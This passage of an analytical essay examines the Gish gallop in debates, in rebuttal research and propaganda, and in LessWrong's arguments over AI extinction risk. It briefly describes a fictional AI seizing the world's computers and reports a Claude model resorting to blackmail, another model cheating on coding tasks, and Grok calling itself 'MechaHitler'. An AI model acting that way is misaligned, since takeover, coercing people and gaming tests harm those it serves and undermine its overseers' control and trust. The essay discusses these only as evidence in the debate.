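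An opinion article in Scientific American, *Trump’s ‘Gish Gallop’ Debate Tactic Comes from Creationists* (2024), recommended spending even less time on the claims. It advised Kamala Harris to call Donald Trump a liar in their upcoming debate and return to her own message without refuting each lie. That may suit a candidate who wants votes, but listeners who wanted to know whether the claims were true would learn only that Harris thought they were false.

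Staying on one point, as Hasan advises, also requires some control over speaking time. An interviewer can repeat a question until the guest answers it. In a formal debate, the galloper's opponent has to stop when their time is up, and the galloper can use the next speech to raise something else.

### Is it enough to name the gallop?

Users of LessWrong, an online forum devoted to clear reasoning, have argued over whether readers can deal with gallops themselves or need moderators. Under *Formative vs. summative evaluations*, a post urging readers to question new ideas as soon as they appear, one commenter argued that gallops can derail discussions on a forum that doesn't constrain criticism. Another thought readers could easily handle a gallop by replying "that's a Gish gallop," voting the comment down, and moving on, since others could object if the label was unfair. The same commenter recommended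 answering a critic who keeps repeating a point once, then linking to that answer after that.

This takes almost no effort and leaves the criticism visible, but it depends on other readers being willing to check whether the label fits, which is tedious with a gallop.

Oliver Habryka, LessWrong's head administrator, was less hopeful about ignoring people. In August 2025 he banned Said Achmiz, a prolific critic, for three years. In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (2025), which is not about gallops, he complained that Achmiz asked short, pointed questions that took authors a long time to answer. Habryka guessed that an acceptable reply takes about five times as long to write as the criticism. That is half of Brandolini's ratio, and it is no better supported by measurement.

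Habryka argued that authors could not safely ignore the questions because newcomers would take silence for an inability to answer. By the third or fourth reply, few people were still voting, so votes no longer reflected what most readers thought. Moderators had tried warnings and a temporary limit on comments. Habryka had also spent about a hundred hours in most years trying to change Achmiz's behavior.

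The ban also had a downside. *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”* (2026) argues that the ban contradicts the forum's stated values, and praises Achmiz as the best person to consult when you worry that a lack of rigor is letting you fool yourself. Habryka himself acknowledged that Achmiz had helped keep LessWrong from becoming a place where nobody criticizes anybody.

Naming a gallop may be enough if most readers follow the discussion and agree with the label. When readers come and go, somebody has to explain the problem again each time, and only a moderator may be able to end the gallop. Limits on the length or number of comments are milder than a ban, but they restrict people who are right just as much.

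### What the experiments on rebuttal tested

Schmid and Betsch also compared two kinds of reply in their experiments. A topic rebuttal corrects the facts, for example by explaining how safe a vaccine is. A technique rebuttal exposes the misleading method, such as demanding that a vaccine be perfectly safe when no medical treatment is. Both reduced the denier's influence, and combining them worked no better than using one.

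Technique rebuttals, which point out the misleading trick an argument uses, should suit a gallop because there are far fewer techniques than claims. A debater who knows five common tricks can respond to an unfamiliar claim without researching it first. But showing that an argument uses a trick doesn't show that its conclusion is false, so the debater still needs the facts eventually.

Another option is to warn people in advance, which John Cook, Stephan Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker (2017) tested in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*. One of their experiments used a petition that presents thousands of people with science degrees as evidence that scientists disagree about climate change. On its own, the petition made strong supporters of free markets less likely to accept human-caused warming. It no longer had this effect when participants first read how the tobacco industry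 had used fake experts. The warning did not mention the petition, so participants must have recognized the method for themselves.

Later studies are less encouraging. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Debunking Interventions to Counter mRNA Vaccination Misinformation* (2022), Schmid and Betsch found that written refutations reduced belief in false claims and protected people against a misleading post. But the refutations didn't make people more willing to get vaccinated, and a follow-up cast doubt on how long the benefits lasted.

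Tobia Spampatti and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing a gallop in *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*. They gave 6,816 people one of six protective messages or none, then showed them a series of 20 real pieces of climate disinformation. The messages gave almost no protection. Most of them promoted things like trust in scientists rather than explaining a misleading technique, so their content may explain the failure, rather than the number of claims.

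In *Refutations of Equivocal Claims*, Ecker and colleagues (2019) tested whether using too many counterarguments makes a rebuttal less effective, and found no such effect. Four to six counterarguments reduced belief in a doubtful claim at least as much as two did. Irrelevant counterarguments did not reduce belief, even though participants rated them as moderately persuasive. A debater with time for six good points on one claim can therefore use them all, but has no reason to add irrelevant ones.

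None of these experiments gave a debater five minutes to answer two dozen claims. Nobody appears to have tested Hasan's three steps, Scott's format, rewording the motion, or asking for the best argument under those conditions. The support for these methods comes from debaters' experience and from reasoning about time. A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could record one gallop, add several replies of equal length, and randomly assign each listener to hear one reply.

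### Whether AI makes refutation cheaper

AI has clearly made replies faster to write. In an experiment by Costello and colleagues, AI gave believers in conspiracy theories detailed answers that a human expert would need a long time to match. Replies also need to be accurate, and in the researchers' earlier work, published in 2024, a professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled AI claims true.

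That record may not carry over to every use. GPT-4o was much less accurate when Hackenburg and colleagues told it to persuade people with facts. Readers can also misuse a correct answer or trust a wrong one. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024), Matthew DeVerna and colleagues showed people news headlines with fact-checks from an early version of ChatGPT. The model correctly identified 90 percent of the false headlines, but on average its fact-checks did not make people better at telling true headlines from false ones. When it wrongly labeled a true headline false, people believed that headline less.

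Current models are much stronger than that one, and a debater could now have a draft answer to all 24 claims before the galloper finishes speaking. The debater would still have only five minutes to deliver it. AI therefore helps most in writing, where checking the claims used to be the main obstacle. It also makes new claims easier to produce, so the ratio in Brandolini's law could stay the same while both sides write more.

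### The firehose of falsehood

A propaganda campaign, unlike a formal debate, has no moderator or closing speech. In *The Russian "Firehose of Falsehood" Propaganda Model*, Christopher Paul and Miriam Matthews (2016) of RAND described Russian propaganda as having four features: it is high in volume and spread over many channels; it is rapid, continuous and repetitive; it has no commitment to objective reality; and it has no commitment to consistency.

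A Gish gallop and a firehose of falsehood both involve making many claims without regard for whether they are true. A gallop usually comes from one speaker, who moves quickly from one claim to the next, while a firehose repeats its claims through news sites, television and social media accounts, many of which hide their connection to the source. Paul and Matthews cite research showing that people find a message more persuasive when it seems to come from several sources, and more believable when they have heard it before.

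Pointing out contradictions also works less well outside a debate. In Tampa, Miller embarrassed Gish by quoting Morris's statement that creationism was science alongside Gish's statement that it was not, and suggested that the two men debate each other. This works against a speaker who has to answer on the spot. In public, a speaker can change his story over time, as Vladimir Putin did when he first denied that the unmarked soldiers in Crimea in 2014 were Russian and later admitted that they were. Different outlets can also contradict each other without anyone having to explain it, and their audiences may never compare them.

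Paul and Matthews doubt that correcting one falsehood at a time, which they call "the squirt gun of truth," can stop this. They recommend getting accurate information out first and warning audiences about the propaganda before it reaches them. They also recommend repeating corrections and offering another explanation to replace the false one. Another suggestion is to counter the propaganda's intended effect directly. If it is meant to weaken support for NATO, for example, a government can make the case for NATO without answering each story. Finally, they suggest reducing the flow of propaganda, for instance by getting platforms to enforce their own rules.

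These proposals draw on psychological research, but Paul and Matthews did not test them against a real campaign. Spampatti and colleagues' results suggest that a general warning may not protect people from a long series of false claims. Reducing the flow of false claims does not depend on persuading anyone, but it gives governments or companies power over what people can read. They may also use that power against accurate criticism.

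AI has already increased the output of at least one propaganda campaign. In *Generative propaganda*, Morgan Wack and colleagues (2025) studied a website with ties to Russia before and after it began using AI to write articles. The site published more and covered a wider range of subjects after the change, and people in a survey experiment found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones. The study does not show that the site changed many minds, since more articles do not guarantee more readers.

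## Charges of gish-galloping in the debate over AI and human extinction

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that an AI much smarter than people would probably kill everyone, because nobody knows how to give it safe goals. Many others disagree. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, calls the thesis unproven in a discussion of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book Yudkowsky wrote with MIRI's president, Nate Soares.

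### The links in Gwern Branwen's story

In 2022 the essayist Gwern Branwen posted a short story on LessWrong, *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*. In it, a routine machine-learning experiment produces an AI that comes to think of itself as "Clippy" and seizes control of the world's computers. Branwen wanted to imagine a sudden takeover using only known effects, so he linked the technical details to research papers. One reader felt "overwhelmed by the number of hyperlinks" and was impressed that each led to a clear example. A user named Jiro offered a "less charitable description" of the links, calling them a Gish gallop.

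Oliver Habryka asked whether any of the linked articles failed to provide a substantial argument. He also called the charge "plausible," and later explained that he meant a probability of about 1 percent. Rob Bensinger of MIRI had taken the word to mean at least 10 percent, and much of the thread was about what "plausible" means. Bensinger said he would normally use "Gish gallop" only for something mainly meant to deceive. That is stricter than the usual definition, which requires only indifference to quality.

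Jiro did not name a bad link, arguing that refuting one would be pointless because so many others would remain. But that argument excuses the accuser from checking anything, and another commenter pointed out that it would apply equally to any scientific paper with a long bibliography. Jiro answered that the admiring reader had treated every link as evidence, so a critic would have to respond to them all.

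Bensinger said he would instead have welcomed a comment from a critic who opened the first three references, explained what was wrong with each, and concluded that the rest would probably fail too. He would have given such a comment a score between +8 and +60, depending on its arguments, and Jiro's between −5 and −30. He would also have accepted a comment from a reader who had not understood the first three references and asked for a simpler version.

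Another commenter replied that a gallop is a set of separate arguments for one position, while the story was more like a single argument with support for each step. This is a good defense if the links support the steps, since a critic could then defeat the scenario by showing that one necessary step can't happen. But a reader who knew many of the cited papers could not work out how the story's AI was supposed to be built. This reader thought the reference to "grokking," in which a neural network suddenly improves long after memorizing its training data, did nothing to explain the plot. If some links don't support any step, refuting them leaves the scenario intact, and a non-expert can't tell which ones matter.

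Two users, LGS and nostalgebraist, did check details. LGS, who also accused the story of galloping, picked out the phrase "learning implicit tree search à la MuZero." MuZero is a Google DeepMind program that plays Go and other games, partly by searching through possible sequences of moves. LGS objected that its designers had built the search in, so it was no evidence that a network can learn to search by itself. Nostalgebraist replied that the network learns to predict the results of that search, and might therefore learn to do something similar internally. LGS answered that this was a possibility, not evidence, and asked for a version that could beat humans at Go with the added search switched off. LGS had a fair point about that citation, but one doubtful link, picked by a critic, does not show that "many of the links" are bad.

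An anonymous cryptography researcher made the other check and found mistakes wherever the story covered subjects the researcher knew. In the story, the AI exploits a flaw in how a zero-knowledge proof system, which proves a statement without revealing the data behind it, handles floating-point numbers. The researcher said that practical systems use whole numbers, because with floating-point arithmetic a one-second proof could take minutes or hours. Branwen replied that cryptocurrency developers make absurd mistakes all the time. They could both be right, since the story needs only one careless developer, but the detail makes the story less likely as a forecast. The researcher ended the exchange by accusing Branwen of exposing the identity of someone who had chosen to post anonymously.

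Branwen had expected some readers to react as Jiro did. In the same thread, he considered publishing the story first without links, so that readers would dismiss it as "made up technobabble gish galloping," and then again with links, so that they would find the papers behind it. He suspected few people would be dedicated enough to check. Another commenter guessed that ten people would skim for every one who read both versions.

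Readers who skim may be persuaded in large part by the number of links, as people with little at stake in Petty and Cacioppo's experiment were by the number of arguments. Jiro's complaint is somewhat apt as a description of that effect, but it fails as an accusation against Branwen, because Jiro gave no evidence that Branwen was indifferent to the quality of the links, and nobody had to answer them by a deadline.

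The commenter who defended the story as a single argument also called tossing around phrases like "Gish Gallop" a "kind of rhetorical dirty pool." The thread supports this criticism, since Jiro's one-line remark drew more than two dozen replies, hardly any of them about machine learning. The accusation takes seconds to make, but an author who wants to rebut it completely has to defend every link in the argument.

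### LessWrong's moderators and the newcomers of 2023

In March 2023, *TIME* published an article by Yudkowsky calling for a worldwide halt to the training of the most powerful AI systems. LessWrong's traffic had doubled in a year, and many of the new users wanted to argue about AI. On April 4 a moderator called Raemon announced stricter standards in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* (2023).

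In a draft reply to newcomers, posted in the comments, the moderator wrote that people had been arriving since the *TIME* article to call the site's users "doomsday cultists and/or gish gallopers." The moderator thought this was a fairly reasonable first impression of an extreme claim, but said that so many people had already made the accusation that anyone who wanted to take part would have to engage with the arguments themselves.

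The moderator, Raemon, conceded that two things about LessWrong can feel like a gallop. One is that many of the arguments for catastrophe are disjunctive, so overturning one will not change everyone's mind. Raemon still, rightly, wanted people to try, because anyone who could disprove or find a way around items in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities," Yudkowsky's 2022 list of about 40 reasons to expect disaster, would make the problem easier. Raemon also recommended that newcomers read a response to the list by Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, to see how an informed critic had answered it.

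The second was the reading, since LessWrong expects people to know its core texts, which run to more than half a million words, or about 33 hours at 250 words a minute. The moderators were also considering a default limit of one comment a day for new users. Under that limit, a newcomer who answered one item of "AGI Ruin" per comment would need more than a month to finish, although they could answer several at once. Experts in any field can reasonably ask critics to do some reading, but a long reading list combined with a limit on replies puts critics in a position a little like Doolittle's. One moderator wrote that there was "something sketchy about rejecting criticism," but also complained that much of what they received repeated old points.

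The claim that the case is disjunctive is open to dispute. Lawfare writes that the risk of extinction depends on three open questions, which makes the case sound conjunctive. An undergraduate who posted to LessWrong a collection of arguments against AI as an existential threat likewise argued that the case is unlikely to hold because it needs many things to be true.

A commenter replied that anyone can split a prediction into as many pieces as they like. "It will rain tomorrow" means that it will rain on this house, the next one, and so on, but the forecast does not become less likely with every house, because rain on the first makes rain on the others almost certain. Sixteen independent steps that are each 90 percent likely have a 19 percent chance of all happening. If the first step is 90 percent likely, and each later one is 99 percent likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance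 is 77 percent. The commenter added that survival can also be described as a series of steps that must all happen, since people must learn to direct AI, coordinate with each other and avoid serious bugs.

For AI to cause human extinction, a few things must all happen: somebody builds a very powerful AI, its goals conflict with human survival, and nobody manages to stop it. People who expect disaster offer several reasons for each step. A critic who feels overwhelmed by the list could start by asking which step each reason supports.

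*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* makes this easier by listing selected counterarguments under each argument, along with the names of people who have discussed the argument favorably. One argument is that highly competent AIs with bad goals will come to control the future. One counterargument is that this seems to apply to corporations too, so somebody needs to explain why corporations are not an existential risk. Readers can also see which arguments overlap. For example, the next argument compares advanced AI to a second species that could overtake humans, as humans overtook other animals, and the two arguments are probably either both sound or both unsound.

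### No standard argument to answer

Some critics complain of a similar difficulty without calling it a Gish gallop. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating human labor, and say critics tell them this will destroy the world. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they write that they would like to answer but can find "no standard argument to respond to" and no single text that the whole AI safety community endorses. They chose Yudkowsky and Soares's book as the closest thing to one.

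They find the book hard to answer because it relies on parables and does not set out its premises clearly. They also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of treating every new piece of evidence as compatible with what the two had always said. If that accusation is accurate, it is more serious than a complaint about the number of arguments, because refuted claims would never get dropped.

Barnett and colleagues' reply to one list shows that a long case can be answered briefly. In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares give six examples of AI behavior as evidence that AIs develop "alien" drives, including a Claude model resorting to blackmail, another cheating on coding tasks, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler." Barnett and colleagues answer all six at once by saying that these behaviors are rare and recognizably human.

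When the essay by Barnett and colleagues appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter called Tristan pointed out in response to that answer that an AI doesn't need alien preferences to be dangerous, because a superintelligent human with selfish goals could also be a disaster. Grok's imitation of Hitler illustrates that human drives don't guarantee safety. The single reply therefore answers the claim that AIs are alien but leaves much of the danger unaddressed.

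Tristan also rejected the excuse that no standard text exists. Critics can read several texts and respond to the best form of the argument, as is normal in universities and elsewhere. Yarrow Bouchard, who had encouraged the crosspost, replied that a critic who does this can end up inventing a new argument. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that AI preferences will be alien, and they would probably object to a version that left this out. When Bouchard asked which version was best, Tristan disclaimed expertise but pointed to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and Rob Miles's videos for the argument that an AI pursuing anything other than humanity's collective preferences would be disastrous.

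Answering one book does not refute a whole community, as Bouchard agreed, but critics can only answer arguments that somebody has stated. Having many authors with different arguments is also not a sign of galloping, since none of them is responsible for the others' claims. A defender who responded to each refutation by switching to another author's version would be doing something like galloping. Asking for the best version, as Bouchard did, gives a critic something definite to answer.

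### Do long arguments filter out the doubters?

People who have studied the case for AI risk often believe it, and they may take this as a sign that the case is good. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes the economist Philip Trammell on how the same pattern could arise for a false claim. People hear a first round of arguments, and those who aren't convinced enough leave. The rest raise objections and hear a second round, and some of them leave too. How convincing an argument seems depends partly on its strength and partly on chance, so the people who remain include many who happened to find the early rounds persuasive.

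Suppose that 1,000 people begin listening to a case with ten steps, and that at each step 80 percent of those still listening accept it and the others leave. Only 134 people hear the last step and 107 accept it, so 80 percent of those who hear the whole case believe it. The others leave at different points, each rejecting a step that most people accept, so believers can correctly say that any given skeptic's objection looks wrong to most people who have considered it. In Trammell's model, most people chosen at random and made to hear everything would remain unpersuaded.

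A user called 1a3orn, whom Noosphere89 also quotes, adds that weak early arguments could protect later ones by driving critics away before they get that far. 1a3orn compares this to advance-fee scams, whose implausible opening emails draw replies from only the most gullible people. An abrasive leader could have the same effect. As with Satta's exhausted citizens, claims then go unanswered, whether or not anyone intends it, because the people who might have answered them have left.

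Raemon, replying to the post, thought it focused too much on whom to defer to. He had once held back from fully accepting the arguments for AI risk because they were complicated and he could imagine clever people persuading him of something false. He changed his mind over about four years, partly because the critics he read, including Robin Hanson, did not seem to understand the main points, let alone answer them. He has since found some critics who engage with most of the real points, but none who convinced him that the risk is small.

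Noosphere89 agreed that bad replies from critics are some evidence for a claim, but thought the filtering was so strong that arguments can provide only limited evidence. Raemon had judged the replies himself, which is better than counting believers. But under Trammell's model, people who stay will find the skeptics' objections weak, so Raemon's experience is to be expected whether the case is sound or the audience has merely been filtered. Filtering also does not show that the conclusion is false, since a long and correct mathematical proof would lose most of its readers too. Paying randomly chosen people to study the whole case along with the best replies would be a fairer test than asking those who chose to stay.

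### Charges against skeptics and the AI industry

Nobody seems to have prominently accused the best-known skeptics and optimists of galloping. Plausible targets would include the web developer Maciej Cegłowski, who gave a talk against fears of superintelligence in 2016, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who published an optimistic essay in 2023. The programmer George Hotz debated Yudkowsky live that year. Cegłowski's talk runs through about a dozen short arguments, but he also published the text, so anyone could take their time replying.

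The undergraduate's collection of skeptical arguments drew similar complaints, though they didn't use the term "Gish gallop". One commenter said that gathering every argument on one side was bound to bring in weak ones, and another called the collection a "shapeless list" because the author had not said which arguments were good. The author replied that readers could judge for themselves, and that the best arguments for a position may still be pretty bad. This is close to the indifference to quality that defines a Gish gallop, but the author admitted it openly and invited corrections.

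In *Criticizing the everything machine* (June 2026), the writer Cory Doctorow, posting as mostlysignssomeportents, applied the term to the AI industry in general. He described a radio producer who wanted him to discuss "whether there's a problem with AI governance" in a 13-minute segment. He asked whether this meant oversight of automated decisions, the siting of data centers, workers' say over AI, the right to opt out of AI customer service, or runaway AI that turns everyone into paperclips. The producer said it meant all of them, which left under three minutes for each. A newspaper editor then asked him for 800 words on the same subject that also covered whether AI is the next Industrial Revolution. Doctorow concluded that the industry has made so many claims that a reasonable critical conversation is almost impossible.

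The time limit was real, but the producer and the editor had set it. Most of the topics on Doctorow's list are worries about AI, not claims by companies selling it. Runaway AI fits the charge especially badly, since Yudkowsky, who has warned about it for years, wants the industry to stop. Doctorow describes something closer to the RAND researchers' firehose, with claims coming from many sources at once, although he doesn't show that the people making them are careless about the truth.

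One online commenter has turned the charge on Doctorow, calling his articles a "gish-gallup of cherry-picked examples." The commenter checked one claim, that the productivity of American workers has declined since the 1970s. Doctorow's own source showed only that productivity had grown more slowly. But the commenter gave no other examples, so the broader accusation about his articles remains unproven.
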